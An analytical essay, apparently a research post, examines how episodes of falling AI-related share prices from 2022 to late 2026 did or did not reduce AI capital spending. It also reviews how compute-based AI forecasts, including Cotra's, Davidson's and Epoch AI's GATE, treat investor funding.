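Meta cut its spending plans even though it did not need investors' money. Its shares fell about 77% between September 2021 and November 2022. Apple's privacy changes and competition from TikTok had hurt its advertising business, interest rates were rising, and many shareholders objected to how much Mark Zuckerberg was spending on virtual reality. In late October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter published an open letter asking Meta to cut capex by at least $5 billion a year and limit virtual reality spending.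 Three days later, the shares fell by almost a quarter after Meta forecast capex of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023.

Meta's capex in 2023 was about 23% below the midpoint of its October plan. Wachter and Wachter put it at $31 billion in 2022 and $28 billion in 2023. The actual decline between the two years was slightly larger, because only the 2023 figure includes principal payments on finance leases.

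The cut reduced Meta's budget for AI hardware, although shareholders had complained most about virtual reality. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality division, lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023, but those losses came largely from research and salaries, which do not count as capex. Meta's capex went mainly to data centers and servers, and the company had told investors that AI accounted for substantially all of the capex growth it planned for 2023.

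Part of the reduction had causes other than investors. Meta attributed some of it to a cheaper data-center design, and in July 2023 it said delays in projects and equipment deliveries had pushed some spending into 2024. Its annual revenue had also fallen for the first time, which might have led it to cut spending regardless of its share price.

Even so, the episode suggests that a skeptical market can influence a company that has enough cash to fund its own spending. Meta's operations generated about $50 billion in 2022, well above its capex, and Zuckerberg controlled the shareholder votes. He may have responded because Meta pays its employees partly in shares, so a collapse in the share price makes it harder to keep them. Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023, and its capex rose to $39 billion in 2024.

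### DeepSeek and GPT-5

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $590 billion of market value, then a single-day record. A week earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research. Investors reasoned that if labs could get such good results so cheaply, they might need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

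This technical progress was bad news for a company that sells computing. Whether cheaper AI reduces total spending depends on how much more people use it when the price falls. If the cost of a task drops by 90% and customers buy 20 times as many tasks, spending on computing doubles.

The hyperscalers did not cut their budgets. Meta had announced three days before the sell-off that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and it kept to that plan. In the following two weeks, Alphabet forecast about $75 billion and Amazon just over $100 billion. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, Meta spent $72 billion, Alphabet $91 billion and Amazon $132 billion. All three paid mostly from operating cash flow, so they did not have to persuade anyone before going ahead. Nvidia's shares had passed their previous record by the end of June.

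GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, is a better test of what happens when a model disappoints. Many users and commentators considered it a small improvement after a long wait, and some customers complained until OpenAI restored access to an older model. Share prices hardly reacted at first. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell about 1.5% on August 19, but the fall cannot be attributed to GPT-5 alone. By then, Sam Altman had told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and a widely discussed MIT report had found that 95% of organizations saw no return from their generative AI projects.

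Spending plans grew soon afterward. In September, news emerged that OpenAI had contracted to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle, and OpenAI signed its letter of intent with Nvidia. The hyperscalers roughly doubled their capex in 2026. Of all the episodes since 2022, GPT-5's reception was the clearest case of AI's capabilities falling short of expectations, but it had the smallest effect on prices.

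### The crash in Chinese AI shares

AI shares fell most in China in 2026. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, lost 40% in less than four months. According to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), this erased about $480 billion of market value. The fall had no obvious trigger, but traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centers.

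The companies' recent results do not explain the crash. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Chinese profits rose 25.7%. The CSI 300 fell 9%* that profits at companies listed in mainland China grew in the three months to June at their fastest pace in nearly five years, with much of the growth at companies linked to AI. The STAR 50 rose 76% in that quarter, then fell 29% between the end of June and early September as investors began to treat AI spending as a cost.

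The earlier rise explains much of the fall. The STAR 50 gained 76% and then lost 40%, which left it about 6% above its level at the start of April. Before the crash, it had traded at nearly 250 times its companies' earnings over the previous year. After the crash, it still traded at around 100 times earnings, compared with 30 times for the Nasdaq 100. At such prices, a small change in expectations for the distant future can cause large losses for investors.

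Some companies also had reason to expect lower sales. Shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts for data centers, fell roughly 60% from their highs in June and July, partly because the US government was moving toward banning them from supplying American data centers. A ban would reduce their revenue no matter how much AI improved or how much American companies spent on it.

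Small investors bore many of the losses. They dominate the Chinese market, and the authorities had encouraged savers to buy shares to help fund the AI boom. Small investors applied for 8,000 times as many shares in the robot maker Unitree as were on offer to them, and the share price halved after trading began in August. The chipmakers MetaX and Moore Threads, which had listed in 2025, also lost half their value after July.

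Companies keep the money they raised before these falls, as Unitree does with the proceeds of its listing. The falls hurt companies that still have to raise money, including listed companies that want to sell more shares. Hong Hao, chief investment officer at Lotus Asset Management, expected the crash to stop many companies from listing. The Straits Times also expected technology companies to raise less money from share sales, but it reported no canceled offerings or cuts in chipmakers' spending. Because the crash began only in July, its effect on a full year's budgets is still unknown.

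Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest buyers of AI computing, list their shares elsewhere and are not in the STAR 50. They can draw on profits from online shopping, games and advertising, so their position is closer to Meta's in 2022 than to Unitree's. The crash could therefore restrict funding for young Chinese chipmakers without directly reducing their largest customers' budgets. If those customers kept buying, revenue could replace some of the money the chipmakers could no longer raise by selling shares.

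### Wall Street in October 2026

The American fall began later and was smaller. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, reached a record on October 6. On October 30, it fell 1.8% and the Nasdaq 2.9%, their worst day since June. By then, the Nasdaq was about 8% below its recent high and had lost 6.45% in October (陈, 2026, *惨烈！英特尔狂泻近29%，英伟达重挫超4%*).

CBS News' *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points* attributes the fall to disappointing results from Alphabet, Amazon and Intel. Associated Press' *The sell-off for tech stocks deepens* (2026) adds broader worries that AI spending might not produce enough profit and that high interest rates might slow data center construction. Investors were also taking profits at the end of the month, with midterm elections a few days away.

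Intel's shares fell 28.6%, the day's most dramatic move, but its weak forecast mainly concerned personal computers. Amazon's results were more relevant to the feedback loop. It had spent $42.4 billion more cash than its operations generated over the previous 12 months, mostly because of investment in AI. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, thought AI shares were entering a "show me" phase, in which investors would want to see results.

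The capex guidance that week gave little sign that companies were losing confidence. Only Microsoft cut its guidance, and late deliveries explained the cut. SpaceX expected to spend up to $88 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Share prices did not simply follow the guidance. Alphabet and Amazon both kept their plans, but Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, while Amazon's fell only 1.4%.

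Nvidia's shareholders gain, at least for a while, when Alphabet spends more, but Alphabet's own shareholders may prefer it to keep the cash. A forecast of higher capex at Alphabet can therefore raise Nvidia's share price and lower Alphabet's. An index of technology shares combines the two responses, so it cannot show directly whether investors want more spending or less.

Companies that depended on lenders had a harder month. Yields on CoreWeave's bonds climbed sharply as investors examined how much debt computing suppliers had taken on. Its shares fell 37% in October, and Nebius's fell almost 35%. These suppliers' customers include the hyperscalers, so if the suppliers could not borrow, those richer companies might never get some of the capacity they were counting on.

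### November and early December

Shares recovered briefly after the elections and then fell much further. On November 5, the S&P 500 dropped 4.4%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the fall to voters' support for limits on data centers. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost about $2.3 trillion of market value, nearly three times what the five hyperscalers expected to spend on capex in 2026.

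Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% that day, its competitor AMD's 17.3%, and the power-equipment maker GE Vernova's 7.5%. Shares in their customers Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell between 2% and 4%. This pattern is consistent with investors expecting companies to build fewer data centers, because less construction reduces suppliers' sales but saves customers money. However, the four customers also have large businesses outside AI, which would have limited their losses anyway.

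A second wave of selling reached its low on November 20. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, report that the S&P 500 fell 3.7% that day, leaving it more than 10% below its October record. Investors again worried about the cost of AI and about politicians who wanted to slow data-center construction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also left suddenly after a scandal. The company's shares fell 13.8% on November 20 and had lost more than a quarter of their value since the scandal began. Most shares outside the technology industry rose, so investors were not simply worried about the whole economy.

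AI shares then regained some of their losses. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported a further rise on December 1. By then, the Nasdaq had recovered a little over two fifths of its losses since its record high. The table compares the Nasdaq's closing level with the yield on ten-year US government bonds on the same days. The October 30 yield is from that afternoon.

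| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq's change that day | Distance below October record | Ten-year bond yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30 | −2.9% | 8% | Fell from 4.98% to 4.92% |
| November 5 | −5.5% | 12% | Fell from 4.90% to 4.84% |
| November 20 | −5.3% | 18% | Fell from 5.04% to 4.93% |
| December 1 | +1.3% | 10% | Rose above 5% |

Interest rates cannot easily explain the timing of these moves. Yields fell on all three of the bad days and rose on the good one, the opposite of what would happen if higher rates were driving AI shares down from day to day. Investors often buy government bonds when they sell shares, which lowers yields. High rates may still have made investors less willing to wait for AI to become profitable. On December 2, the ten-year yield was 5.08%, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks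 end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

The recovery did not last long. Choe (2026) reports in *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* that falls in AI shares on December 4 wiped out the market's gains for the week, even though weak employment figures had eased fears about interest rates. The Nasdaq lost 2.4%. Nvidia fell 7.8%, a day after lawmakers questioned Huang, who was by then back as chief executive.

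Investors had also learned that OpenAI was missing its sales targets. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. Annualized revenue was already approaching $50 billion in early October, so sales seem to have grown slowly over those two months, although both numbers are rounded and may not use the same method. Of all the news that autumn, this mattered most for the feedback loop, because OpenAI needs either customers or investors to pay for the computing it has ordered.

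It is too early to know whether the fall will reduce spending, because the hyperscalers normally give detailed guidance for the next year with their results in late January or early February. Unchanged 2027 budgets would not prove that investor confidence doesn't matter, because a shortage of chips can keep spending high even as funding weakens.

The market for new shares is an earlier indicator, and it stayed open. Anthropic listed on November 19, during a seven-day losing streak for the S&P 500, and still sold its shares above the midpoint of the original price range. Troise and Veiga call it the largest public share offering ever. The shares briefly reached $115.10 on the first day. They fell 9.1% on the second, to $88.30, still above the offering price of $83.

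Even a company that relied heavily on outside investors could therefore raise a lot of money during the sell-off. But some of the demand came from Anthropic's suppliers, which benefit directly from its spending and had agreed in advance to buy at any price. OpenAI, which may list in 2027, would be a harder test of whether such a company can raise money, since its customers cover a much smaller share of its costs than Anthropic's do.

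### Falling shares and faster progress

AI progress seems to have been speeding up when investors lost confidence in the autumn of 2026. This is the opposite of the simple account of the feedback loop, in which investors lose confidence because AI improves more slowly than they had hoped. On November 5, the day of the 4.4% fall, the research organization METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

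Outsiders cannot fully check this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Epoch AI had found steady progress in its index of leading models from all developers, so the acceleration may be specific to Anthropic or too recent to appear in the index.

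A second measurement covers public models. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On November 20, the day the sell-off reached its low, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

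METR had estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours in August 2025. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks changed, but they suggest that the horizon grew about twelvefold in 15 months. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, it would have grown by about a third between October 6 and November 20, 2026, roughly the same period in which the Nasdaq fell 18% from its record.

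There is no evidence that traders were responding to METR's reports, and the matching dates are probably a coincidence. AI shares can fall even while models are improving, because their prices also depend on how much of AI's value companies can collect, how long investors have to wait for it, and whether governments will allow the construction.

In Wachter and Wachter's investment condition, a higher required return reduces the amount of capital companies want, while higher productivity increases it. If the required return rose from 15% to 16%, companies would want about 3.6% less capital. A 3.8% gain in productivity would offset that drop. On this calculation, ordinary changes in interest rates should matter little while AI is improving quickly, if better models also make capital more productive for its owners.

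Investors have good reason to doubt that last condition. A model with a longer time horizon can do more valuable work, but competition may force its developer to charge less for it, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Politics can also limit investment, because a company cannot build a data center without permission, however productive the equipment would be. Fast progress could increase public opposition if more people came to fear for their jobs or safety. In that case, better AI would reduce spending through politics while strengthening the commercial case for it.

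Investors may also have already expected progress this fast, in which case only the bad news about sales and regulation would have moved prices. This would fit with Andrews and Farboodi, who found no clear response in share prices to model releases.

If budgets shrink in 2027, AI progress would later slow for lack of new computing power. Someone who looked only at the models might conclude that AI had reached a technical limit, even though the original cause was a change in investors' views about profits or politics.

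### How much these episodes can show

Only four of the episodes have both a market price and a full year of later spending data. Spending fell in two of them, self-driving cars and Meta, and rose in the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-5. Share prices fell much further and for longer before the cuts than in the other two episodes, which suggests that companies can ignore a fall lasting a day or a month more easily than one lasting a year.

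The four cases are not independent, however. The self-driving and Meta episodes both took place in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the fastest pace in decades, which could have lowered share prices and budgets in both cases. DeepSeek and GPT-5 belong to the same boom, in which hyperscalers had plenty of cash and customers wanted more computing than they could get. Two cases without a cut are also weak evidence that sell-offs don't reduce spending. If half of all sell-offs led to lower spending, there would still be a one-in-four chance that two in a row did not.

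Lost confidence may have reduced capex even when capex rose. The five hyperscalers' spending grew 69% in 2025, but nobody knows whether it would have grown faster without the DeepSeek sell-off. Meta's 2023 capex was about 10% below the previous year's but 23% below its own earlier plan, so the size of the apparent effect depends heavily on the comparison. Estimating the loop gain would require knowing what companies would otherwise have spent, and no such figure exists for most of these episodes.

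Even a few cases can disprove a claim that something always happens. DeepSeek shows that a leading supplier's shares can fall by a record amount without its customers cutting their budgets. Meta's cut is evidence against the claim that ample cash and a founder's control always protect a budget, although late deliveries and cheaper designs explain part of it. Technical progress doesn't always keep investors' support either. Argo AI lost its funding while its cars were still improving, and American AI shares fell in 2026 while METR was measuring rapid progress.

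| Episode | Main news | Fall in prices | Spending over the next year | Who was paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, 1970s | Critical review; new US rules on defense research | No market price | Cut sharply | Governments |
| AI research, late 1980s | Costly expert systems; cheaper rival computers | Lisp-machine market collapsed | Cut sharply | Governments and business customers |
| Self-driving cars, 2022 | Profits further away; higher interest rates | Aurora almost 90% | Argo closed; Waymo shrank slightly but survived | Carmakers; Alphabet |
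| Meta, 2022–2023 | Weak advertising; virtual-reality costs | 77% | Capex down about 10% | Meta's own cash flow |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A good model at low cost | Nvidia 17% in a day | Five-firm capex up 69% in 2025 | Mostly hyperscalers' cash flow |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | A smaller improvement than many expected | Nasdaq about 1.5% in a day | Capex roughly doubled in 2026 | Hyperscalers' cash flow, with more debt |
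| China, July–October 2026 | No obvious trigger | STAR 50 40% | Not yet known; fewer listings expected | Small investors, state funds and company profits |
| United States, October–December 2026 | Doubts about returns; interest rates; politics | Nasdaq 18% at its low | Not yet known; 2026 plans almost unchanged | Cash flow, debt and new shares |

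## How forecasts of AI should treat the spending trend

The episodes in which investors lost confidence are too few to show when AI spending will next fall, but anyone who forecasts AI from the growth of compute still has to assume something about that spending. Most forecasters have worked out how much companies or governments could afford, but few have considered that investors might stop wanting to pay.

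### Forecasts that cost would end the trend

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every 3.4 months. The period ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go. OpenAI said cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it could last several more years if companies had enough economic reason to pay.

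Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the money would run out. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every T years, with T between 1.1 and 1.4. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the cost would reach a limit M after this many years:

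T × log₁₀(M / $10 million)

For a private company, Carey set M at $20 billion, close to the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and found that the trend could last 3.7 to 4.6 years. For the US government, a limit of $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, gave about five to six years, and much cheaper chips could add another three or four. Carey called these figures upper bounds because the trend could stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people expected.

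Carey's deadline for private companies fell between the spring of 2022 and early 2023. Growth had slowed by then, even though nobody had come close to spending $20 billion on one training run. The fast growth originally measured may have been partly due to which models were chosen. Later measurements, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, put the doubling time at 5.7 months, and at 10 months for the very large corporate models that appeared from 2015. If growth had continued at the rate Carey started from, the largest run in late 2026 would cost at least $11 trillion.

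Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar argument in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They extended the 3.4-month doubling in compute at cloud companies' prices. On that path, the largest run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP by May 2027. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest and suspected it already had. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted.

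Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break, but compute kept growing. Under the old trend, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates fivefold annual growth since 2020. After four years at the slower rate, compute would be about a 28th of what the old trend would have produced, but still 625 times the starting amount. Lohn and Musser concluded that progress would probably depend more on better algorithms than on scaling up compute. Anyone who therefore expected modest budgets would not have foreseen the boom that followed. In its *Summary of Scaling AI*, CSET still thought that demand for the largest models was slowing.

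Calculations of what companies can afford have also supported optimistic forecasts. The think tank CNAS (2024) projected that private companies of today's size could pay for about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as if they were additional chips. But a company that can afford to spend that much may still decide that the result isn't worth it, or its lenders may.

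### Cotra's path

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated when someone would be able to pay for the compute needed to train transformative AI. Cotra based the amount of compute on comparisons with biology, such as the computing done by a human brain. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that Cotra also assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, with companies' spending doubling about every two years after that. Growth would slow as spending approached a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and spending would then grow with GDP at about 3% a year.

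Cotra based the growth rate on an estimate of what an AI company could spend by 2040. The leading companies each held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion, and Cotra thought they could borrow up to half of their market value. The estimate therefore depends on investors' opinions, since a company whose share price halves could borrow only half as much. Even so, the projected spending rises steadily.

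In 2022, Cotra responded to a fall in technology shares by writing that a $1 billion training run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely". From June to October of that year, a forecasting tournament asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, how much the most expensive run by the end of 2024 would cost. Their median forecast was $35 million, and their longer-range answers implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years. Some of them pointed out that major companies were cutting costs. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the most expensive run so far had passed $35 million. A weak market may have made these forecasts too cautious, though other superforecasters applied a modest multiple to the costs they knew about.

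Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra's forecast of willingness to spend was fairly close. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the predicted 30%. Cotra thought a $20 million training run was likely by the end of 2020. Reaching $1 billion in 2025 from there requires spending to grow roughly 2.2- to 2.7-fold a year, and Cottier and colleagues later measured growth of 2.4-fold.

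Cotra's path after 2025, in which spending doubles every two years, looks much too slow so far. That is growth of 1.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold a year. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending would reach about $6 billion in 2030 at Cotra's rate and about $525 billion at Epoch AI's. Both rates could be wrong, but a forecaster who picks either one is making a very large assumption about investors.

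### Davidson's wake-up and GATE's planner

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, made spending respond to progress. The report estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is the product of three quantities:

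effective compute = software quality × compute per dollar × dollars spent

Spending in Davidson's model speeds up once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, a point called the wake-up. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide deck, attributes this to a feedback loop in which AI progress attracts investment and investment drives further progress. Automation also speeds up research on chips and algorithms. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years if AI does none of the chip and algorithm research and about five years if it does.

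In this model, investors react to what AI can already do. Davidson estimates that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output, so the wake-up corresponds to about $3 trillion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $108 billion. Revenue understates the value AI could add if companies used it fully, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that investors moved well before Davidson's wake-up point. Davidson's investors wait for the capability, so they can't be disappointed in the way that investors who pay in advance can, and nothing in the model makes them withdraw.

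Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), goes further and calculates how much the world ought to invest. It assumes a planner who controls the whole economy, knows how AI will develop, and chooses the budget that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the best budget for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The figure is this high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do even half of that work, having it one year sooner would be worth about $25 trillion.

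The planner never has to convince lenders or sell shares. Users can add a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. This and an adjustment for benefits that AI companies cannot capture reduce the budget to about 15% of world output, which is still about 20 times what the five hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026. Potlogea and Ho don't know why actual investment is so much lower. They mention regulation and taxes, and acknowledge that investors may see something the model leaves out.

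The uncertainty option lets beliefs change as results come in, so the planner could cut spending after learning that AI had stalled. Even with this option, spending could not fall because of a credit squeeze or an election.

### Time horizons when compute slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) asks how much a slowdown would matter for AI's abilities. It measures them by METR's 50% time horizon. The horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A, and algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

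Y = F(A × C)

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total, the equations reduce to a simple proportion:

growth of Y = c × growth of (C + E)

Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimated c from OpenAI's history and applied it to the company's spending projection, reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028.

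| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen in the slow period. OpenAI's compute keeps growing throughout this projection, so these delays don't require spending to fall. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts that growth will slow but not reverse. However, Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that weak revenue could sharply cut scaling.

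As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the compute differs. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, but leveled off somewhat at the highest compute levels. When they allowed for these diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. When they dropped the assumption that researchers' labor doesn't matter, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

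Progress in 2026 has been faster than this theory would suggest. OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget that year, which would provide about 4.5 times as much computing with better chips. Compute and horizons grew at almost the same rate in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, but METR's November 2026 figure has horizons growing about tenfold a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours. At the latest rate, they would reach one month of work, or about 170 hours, around September 2027. This is earlier than even the old trend implied, although METR has changed its tasks in the meantime.

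One explanation is that AI now does part of the research, which the theory rules out by assuming that compute is the only bottleneck. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, though more work on algorithms would make up part of the difference. It also predicted that AI would speed up research once horizons reached tens of hours. If AI is already doing so, a spending cut would slow progress less than the proportion implies. It would still slow progress, because AI systems that do research need compute too.

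The proportion is also unreliable for a sharp cut. Taken literally, it implies that progress stops if compute stays level and that AI gets worse if compute shrinks. But a lab would keep its old models, and a constant number of experiments would still produce new ideas, though at a slowing rate.

| Forecast | Assumption about money | Can spending fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | Cost rises until nobody can pay | Mentions an early halt but does not model it |
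| Lohn and Musser | Cost rises to implausible levels | Growth has to slow |
| Cotra | Fixed path to 1% of GDP | No |
| Davidson | Budgets rise, and faster once AI is useful | No |
| *GATE* | A planner chooses the best budget | In principle, if AI stalls |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's own projection | Growth slows; a web tool accepts other paths |

### What 14 years without a reversal can show

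Suppose, as an example, that spending on the largest training runs has risen every year for 14 years, roughly the time since AlexNet. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to turn such a record into a probability. If an event has happened s times in n years, the chance that it happens next year is:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no reversals of the spending trend in 14 years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/16 chance, or about 6%, of a reversal in the next year. If that chance stays the same each year, the probability of four more years without a reversal is (15/16)⁴, or about 77%.

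The same record is also compatible with a much higher risk. If the yearly chance of a reversal is p, the probability of 14 years without one is (1 − p)¹⁴. This drops below 5% only when p exceeds about 19%, so any rate up to about 19% fits the record at the usual 95% confidence level. At that limit, the chance of four more years without a reversal is about 42%.

The answer also depends on what counts as a reversal. The five hyperscalers' capex fell by about 3% in 2023. If that counts as one reversal in 14 years, Laplace's rule gives a 12.5% chance of a reversal each year, which implies a 59% chance of four years without one.

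A more serious problem is that the rule assumes conditions were the same in all 14 years. For most of that time, the biggest spenders could pay for their data centers out of operating cash flow, and their capex overtook it only in 2026. Years when companies didn't need outside funding are weak evidence about years when they do. If only one year under the new conditions counts, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of a reversal in the next year, and any rate up to 95% fits the record. Spending may prove just as stable under the new conditions, but one year is too little evidence to establish that.

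### Why one trend line is not enough

A second example shows how much a slowdown in growth would matter. If training compute grows fivefold a year for four years, it increases by a factor of 5⁴, or 625. If it grows fivefold in the first year and 1.4-fold in each of the next three, it increases by a factor of 5 × 1.4³, or about 14. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the first path cuts a model's prediction error by about 28% and the second by about 12%, before any gains from better algorithms.

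The second path is a severe case, because companies that keep spending the same amount still add new chips every year. Suppose spending has been doubling annually and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year. If spending then stays flat and companies retire no chips, the stock of computing still grows about 2-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. Training compute that kept pace with the stock would reach about 28 times its starting level instead of 14. To hold the stock's growth to 1.4-fold a year, companies would have to cut annual spending by about 60% and keep it there.

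A reversal could also come earlier or later. The table combines the severe slowdown with the two yearly risks from the Laplace example.

| Year in which growth drops to 1.4-fold | Compute after four years | Chance at 6% a year | Chance at 19% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 times | 6% | 19% |
| Second | 14 times | 6% | 16% |
| Third | 49 times | 5% | 13% |
| Fourth | 175 times | 5% | 10% |
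| No drop | 625 times | 77% | 42% |

The median forecast is 625-fold growth at the lower risk and 175-fold at the higher one, although both risks fit the same record. The averages are about 500-fold and 290-fold, and neither is one of the five outcomes. The first row is the least realistic because companies have already paid for much of the capacity that will open in 2027.

Forecasters should publish separate spending scenarios, each with a probability, instead of blending them into one line. Epoch AI does part of this in its projection of how many large models developers will train by 2030, which has a conservative and an aggressive scenario and uses investment as one of its inputs. Besides a lower growth rate, a scenario in which funding shrinks should specify how far spending falls, how long the fall lasts, and how many months pass before labs have less new computing power than they planned.

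Every forecast should also state where the money comes from. "Training compute will grow fivefold a year" is a claim about both chips and investors. It would be more useful if it included how much hyperscalers' capex must reach by 2028 and what share of that outside financing must cover. Readers could then revise the forecast when the financing changes, even if they know little about AI. Forecasts made with newer methods still need this information. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that uses time horizons to set how much effective compute an automated programmer requires, so its dates still depend on how fast compute grows.

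### Indicators to watch

Several published figures would help to show which branch is coming true.

| Indicator | Late 2026 | What would point to a contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capex guidance for 2027, due around the end of January | Amazon and Alphabet have announced increases | A total below 2026's, without late deliveries to explain it |
| Capex compared with operating cash flow | $556.9 billion against $542.9 billion in nine months | A wider gap while borrowing gets more expensive |
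| Borrowing by Oracle and CoreWeave | CoreWeave's bond yields rose sharply in October | A failed bond sale, or a junk rating for Oracle |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | About $50 billion, nearly 20% below target | Further missed targets without new funding |
| Price of computing at short notice | High enough to push Anthropic into a loss | A fall while customers' spending slows |

The guidance will get the most attention, but during a shortage it could stay high for a while after investors have turned cautious. The price of computing rented at short notice should react sooner, because buyers who lose their funding stop bidding. That price may also fall because supply has caught up with demand, so it should be read alongside OpenAI's revenue and the cost of borrowing.

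Forecasters should choose their thresholds before the figures come out. Otherwise they can easily explain away a bad quarter as a delay or treat a one-day fall in share prices as the end of the boom.

### Whether forecasts attract capital

A forecast of AI spending could affect the spending it describes. OpenAI's 2018 analysis of growth in compute is an early example of how companies use such trends. Carey notes that Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a congressional committee that year he expected the growth to continue for another five years. According to AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Brockman also cited the trend as a reason to take near-term AGI seriously. AI Impacts points out that the same data support a more pessimistic reading, because if compute had been growing faster than people realized, then each unit of it had achieved less than they thought, and the growth would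 be harder to sustain.

More recent forecasts come closer to investment advice. Potlogea and Ho conclude from GATE that the world may be investing too little in AI, though they say readers should weigh this against AI's harms. Wachter and Wachter quote Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's forecast that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". His company needs some of that money, and suppliers who believe the forecast have a reason to build the factories that would make the spending possible.

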